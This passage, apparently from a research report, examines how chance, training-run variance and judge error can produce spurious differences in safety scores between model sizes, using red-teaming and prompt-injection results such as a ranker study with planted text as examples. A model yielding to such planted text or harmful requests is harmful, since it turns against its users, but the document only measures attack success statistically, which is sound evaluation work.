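In the example this gives 15% for both models. A single correction for every model, like the one in the 150-model study, would not work here. Using the average F of 4% for both sizes would give corrected rates of 17.0% and 13.0% and widen the false gap to 4.0 points. Separate corrections need many labelled answers, because estimating an F of 4% from 200 harmless answers still leaves a standard error of 1.4 points.

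Judge error matters most when the true rate of harmful answers is close to zero, because the measured rate then consists largely of false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers could produce scores like those of the Qwen3.5 models on SSP-Bench even if the models hardly ever gave a harmful answer. When an attack succeeds almost every time, differences between sizes can't appear either. A harder or easier set of prompts would separate the models better, but changing the prompts can also make a nearly flat trend across sizes steep, as it did for Gemma 3.

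## How often chance alone produces a reversal

How much a reversal proves depends on how often chance differences in training and testing would produce one.

### Orders that arise by chance

Suppose size makes no difference and each model's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. Every order of k models is then equally likely, and there are k! of them (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Only two orders are steady, one rising throughout and one falling throughout, so the probability of a steady line is

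2 / k!

By chance alone, scores would only rise or only fall with size in 33% of families with three sizes, 8.3% with four and 1.7% with five, so most families would look non-monotonic. With four sizes, the scores would change direction once in 50% of families and twice, the maximum, in 42%, so the two changes in Gemma 3's privacy scores are unremarkable. On average, chance produces 2(k − 2)/3 changes in a family of k sizes, or four in a family of eight. The scores of the eight InternVL3.5 models on the mechanics questions changed direction only three times.

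By the same calculation, chance rarely produces a steady trend across many models. In SafeRBench, safety scores rose at every step up in size across seven DeepSeek-R1 models. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven scores, only 2 (0.04%) rise or fall at every step. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the trend, though a difference in training recipe could still account for it.

### When larger models really are safer

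Now suppose the larger of two models would be safer by d points if we could average over many training runs. With one model per size, each score has a standard error of s. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the two scores come out in the wrong order with probability

Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The factor √2 appears because both scores vary.

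The best available value of s is 3.44 points, from the 150 retrained 1B models. The value may differ at other sizes. In the same project, twelve assistants trained on the main corpus ranged over 5.9 points at 150M, 14.0 at 300M and 5.7 at 1B. The value also depends on the test. Chang and colleagues found that s was 4.51 points for harmless prompts and 3.02 with a different judge. Correcting for their main judge's errors roughly halves the average non-refusal rate. If s shrinks in proportion, it is about 1.8 points.

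| True difference d | Chance of a reversal, s = 1.8 | s = 3.44 | s = 4.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35% | 42% | 44% |
| 3 points | 12% | 27% | 32% |
| 5 points | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| 10 points | under 0.1% | 2% | 6% |

These chances add up across a family. With s = 3.44, if a family of four sizes improves by exactly five points at each step, 15 points in all, at least one neighbouring pair will be in the wrong order 43% of the time. With ten points at each step, this falls to about 6%.

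Chang and colleagues checked the formula on their own models, comparing training corpora instead of sizes. The formula predicted that comparisons of single models would rank two corpora in the wrong order 25.7% of the time, and the observed rate was 23.4%. The order was wrong 45% of the time for corpora less than one point apart and 0.6% of the time for corpora at least eight points apart.

### Two drops of very different size

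Gemma 3's rate of unsafe answers on SSP-Bench falls by 1.1 points from 12B to 27B. Deniz and colleagues count two models as distinguishable if their scores differ by more than one point, so this pair barely meets that threshold. The threshold is too low, because the choice of prompts alone would give the difference a standard error of 1.2 points if the two sets of answers were independent.

Both models answered the same prompts, which usually makes a comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the standard error of the difference is often about the same as that of one model's score. Here that would be 0.85 points, which is still too large for a drop of 1.1 points to be convincing.

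Differences between training runs make the drop even less informative. With s = 3.44, two sizes with the same true rate would differ by at least 1.1 points 82% of the time. Even the jump of 6.9 points from 4B to 12B, about six times its sampling error, is only 1.4 times the standard error once variation between runs is included, or 2.7 times with s = 1.8. We can be confident that the 12B checkpoint is less safe on this test than the 4B one, but less confident that another pair of training runs would give the same result.

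Qwen3's drop from 75.3% to 3.3% between the 0.6B and 1.7B checkpoints in the ranker study is far too large for chance to explain. It is nearly 100 times its sampling error and about 15 times the standard error that s = 3.44 implies. The gap is also almost unchanged, at 74.6% against 1.9%, when Yin and colleagues put the planted text at the start of the document instead of the end.

Their sizes may not have caused the difference. The value of 3.44 is for an average over many attacks, and runs may differ much more on a single attack. If each run also had an even chance of falling into a group that nearly always resists the attack or a group that usually gives in, a drop like Qwen3's would occur in a quarter of neighbouring pairs, and a rise of the same size in another quarter. It is unknown whether Qwen3's runs behave this way.

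### Six harmful answers from Llama 3

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, report a reversal that looks statistically significant. They gave each model 73 requests for dangerous instructions and 73 for offensive text, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers to the requests for dangerous instructions, while the 70B gave six.

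If the 146 answers were shuffled at random between the two models, the probability that all six would fall to the same model is 0.028 (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Because both models received the same requests, we can also compare them request by request. The 70B does worse on all six requests where they differ, which has a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031.

If GPT-4o mislabelled just one answer in 146, that could move the result across the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value would rise to 0.12 if one more of the 8B's answers had been labelled harmful, and to 0.058 if one of the 70B's six harmful answers had been labelled harmless.

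This was also one of six comparisons between sizes in the English tests.

| Family | Request | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT, 7B and 13B | Harmful | 50.7% | 39.7% |
| AceGPT, 7B and 13B | Offensive | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| Jais, 13B and 30B | Harmful | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Jais, 13B and 30B | Offensive | 42.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Harmful | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Offensive | 21.9% | 26.0% |

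The larger model does worse in three rows, better in two and the same in one. If we treat the answers as independent, none of the other five differences has a p-value below 0.1. The more comparisons someone makes, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by chance. For m independent comparisons, the chance that at least one has a p-value of p or less is

1 − (1 − p)^m,

which is 16% for p = 0.028 and m = 6. Comparisons that share requests are not independent, but the simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, doesn't require independence and gives 0.17. Someone who had singled out this pair before the test could use the original 0.03. Someone who searches many papers for striking reversals is making far more than six comparisons and should correct for more.

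Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that better architecture explains the 8B's result, though they note that training data and safety fine-tuning might too. Architecture is an odd explanation for a difference within one family, since the 70B presumably shares most of the 8B's design. Testing both checkpoints on several hundred new requests would be an easy way to find out whether the difference is real or due to chance.

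### Why more prompts cannot remove the run effect

Adding prompts measures one checkpoint more precisely but doesn't reduce the run effect. If two models have harmful-answer rates near 15% and a run effect of 3.44 points each, the standard error of the difference between them is 7.0 points with 100 prompts, 5.1 with 1,000 and 4.9 with 10,000. No number of prompts can bring it below 3.44 × √2, or 4.86. Repeating the same prompts helps even less, because Chang and colleagues estimate that random variation in the answers contributed only 0.15 points to each model's average.

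Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, meaning that a researcher treats repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies the idea to language models and gives a standard formula for the cost. If a study takes n answers from each model, the variance of its average is larger than for n unrelated answers by a factor of

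1 + ρ(n − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. In the example above, ρ is only about 0.009. But with 1,000 prompts the factor is already 10, so the answers tell us about as much as 98 answers from 98 separately trained models would. With 10,000 prompts the equivalent is 108, and no number of prompts can raise it above 109.

A permutation test treats the training run as the unit. Suppose a developer trains n models at each of two sizes. If size made no difference, the labels "small" and "large" would be interchangeable, so the test tries every way of assigning them and counts how many give a gap at least as large as the observed one. Even if every large model does worse than every small one, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than

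2 / C(2n, n),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n models out of 2n.

| Runs per size | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

A released family has only one run per size, so this test can't provide evidence of a difference between any two sizes. Five runs per size are just enough for a difference to remain significant after correcting for six comparisons.

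The average non-refusal rate of Chang and colleagues' assistants on adversarial prompts was 78.4% at 150M, 70.3% at 300M and 49.1% at 1B. Some 300M assistants had higher rates than some 150M ones, but all twelve 1B assistants had lower rates than all twelve at 300M. The p-value for that last difference depends heavily on what we count as a separate unit. If we count each assistant, it is below one in a million. But each group of twelve comes from only three pretraining runs, and with three runs per size the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. The 21-point difference is probably real, though the test alone can't establish it.

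The p-value also reaches its minimum only when the two groups do not overlap. If s is 3.44, a standard calculation gives about eight runs per size for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, about 21 for a three-point difference, and about 150 for the 1.1-point difference in Gemma 3.

### What current guidance covers

Recent guidance on statistics for model evaluations deals mainly with the questions and the answers. Wang divides the variance of a score in two:

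total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

The data variance comes from which questions the tester happened to choose, and the prediction variance from differences between a model's answers to the same question. Wang recommends comparing models question by question and averaging several answers to each. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a tester who does neither can distinguish two models with accuracies near 50% only if they differ by about 11 points. Doing both lowers that to two to four points. Wang lists training seeds as a further source of prediction variance, but warns that retraining with new seeds and retesting on the same questions does not measure the data variance.

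The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on evaluation statistics in February 2026. Its summary, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. NIST recommends that evaluators say which accuracy they are estimating, and demonstrates a statistical model that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A claim about how safe a model is normally concerns the wider population, and a claim about how safe a model size is must also cover other models that the same training recipe could have produced.

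Software and methods already exist for the earlier steps. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores and first tests whether any language models differ, which limits false alarms from many pairwise comparisons. It treats each language model as a fixed effect, so its conclusions apply only to the checkpoints tested. To draw conclusions about sizes, an analyst would have to add the training run as a random effect, which requires repeated runs to estimate.

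### A nested design for all four effects

An experiment that separates size, recipe, run and measurement could use three sizes and two recipes, with both recipes at every size. For each of the six combinations, the experimenter does three pretraining runs and puts each resulting base model through post-training twice with different seeds. That makes 18 base models and 36 assistants. The analysis then fits

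score = average + size + recipe + (size × recipe) + pretraining run + post-training seed + measurement error.

The term in brackets measures how much the effect of size differs between the two recipes. The design is called nested because each assistant comes from one pretraining run, and each run uses one combination of size and recipe.

| Effect | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Size | Average scores of different sizes with the same recipe |
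| Recipe | Average scores of different recipes at the same size |
| Pretraining run | Base models with the same size and recipe, after allowing for post-training variation |
| Post-training seed | Two assistants built on the same base model |
| Measurement error | The same assistant with new prompts, new answers and a second judge |

People should also label a sample of answers from each size to correct for the judge's errors.

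Chang and colleagues give a formula for the precision of such a design. With B pretraining runs and P post-training seeds for each, the squared standard error of the average is

σ_B²/B + σ_P²/(B × P).

The estimated spread is 2.7 points between pretraining runs (σ_B) and 2.1 points between post-training seeds (σ_P). Two pretraining runs with one seed each give a standard error of 2.43 points, lower than the 2.93 from one run with four seeds. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 12 pretraining runs with one seed each. This design uses three runs with two seeds each, which give a standard error of 1.79 points for each combination of size and recipe. The standard error of a difference between two sizes, averaged over both recipes, is also 1.79 points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a size effect of about 5.5 points.

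Pretraining would take most of the compute. If compute scales in proportion to model size from the 150-model project's figures, the same design at 1B, 3B and 7B would take roughly 49,000 H200 GPU-hours for pretraining, 4,000 for post-training and 260 for testing. The whole 150-model project used only 11,400 GPU-hours because it started from public base models.

An experimenter can use fewer repeat runs by estimating the variation between runs jointly for all sizes. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of small language models. With one run of each, its equation had as many unknowns as observations, so the researchers could not estimate the noise. They then trained 15 of the configurations twice and one five times, and pooled the differences between repeats into one estimate. Two runs per size would allow the same approach for a model family. The approach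 assumes that runs vary equally at every size, and the wide spread of the 300M assistants gives some reason to doubt that.

Leaving out repeated pretraining would save the most compute, but it would also remove the largest part of the run effect in the 150-model experiment. *GSLM2* (2026) found a similar result in speech models. It repeated both the pretraining of an encoder, which turns sound into units, and the training of the language model that uses those units. Encoder pretraining contributed more variation than language model training on every measure.

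If compute also grows in proportion to the amount of training text, pretraining a second Gemma 3 27B would take about 2.8 million H200 hours. Google could repeat only the post-training with much less compute. The spread in scores between those repeats would give a minimum for the variation between full training runs. If that spread were already several points, chance would be enough to explain the drop from 12B to 27B.
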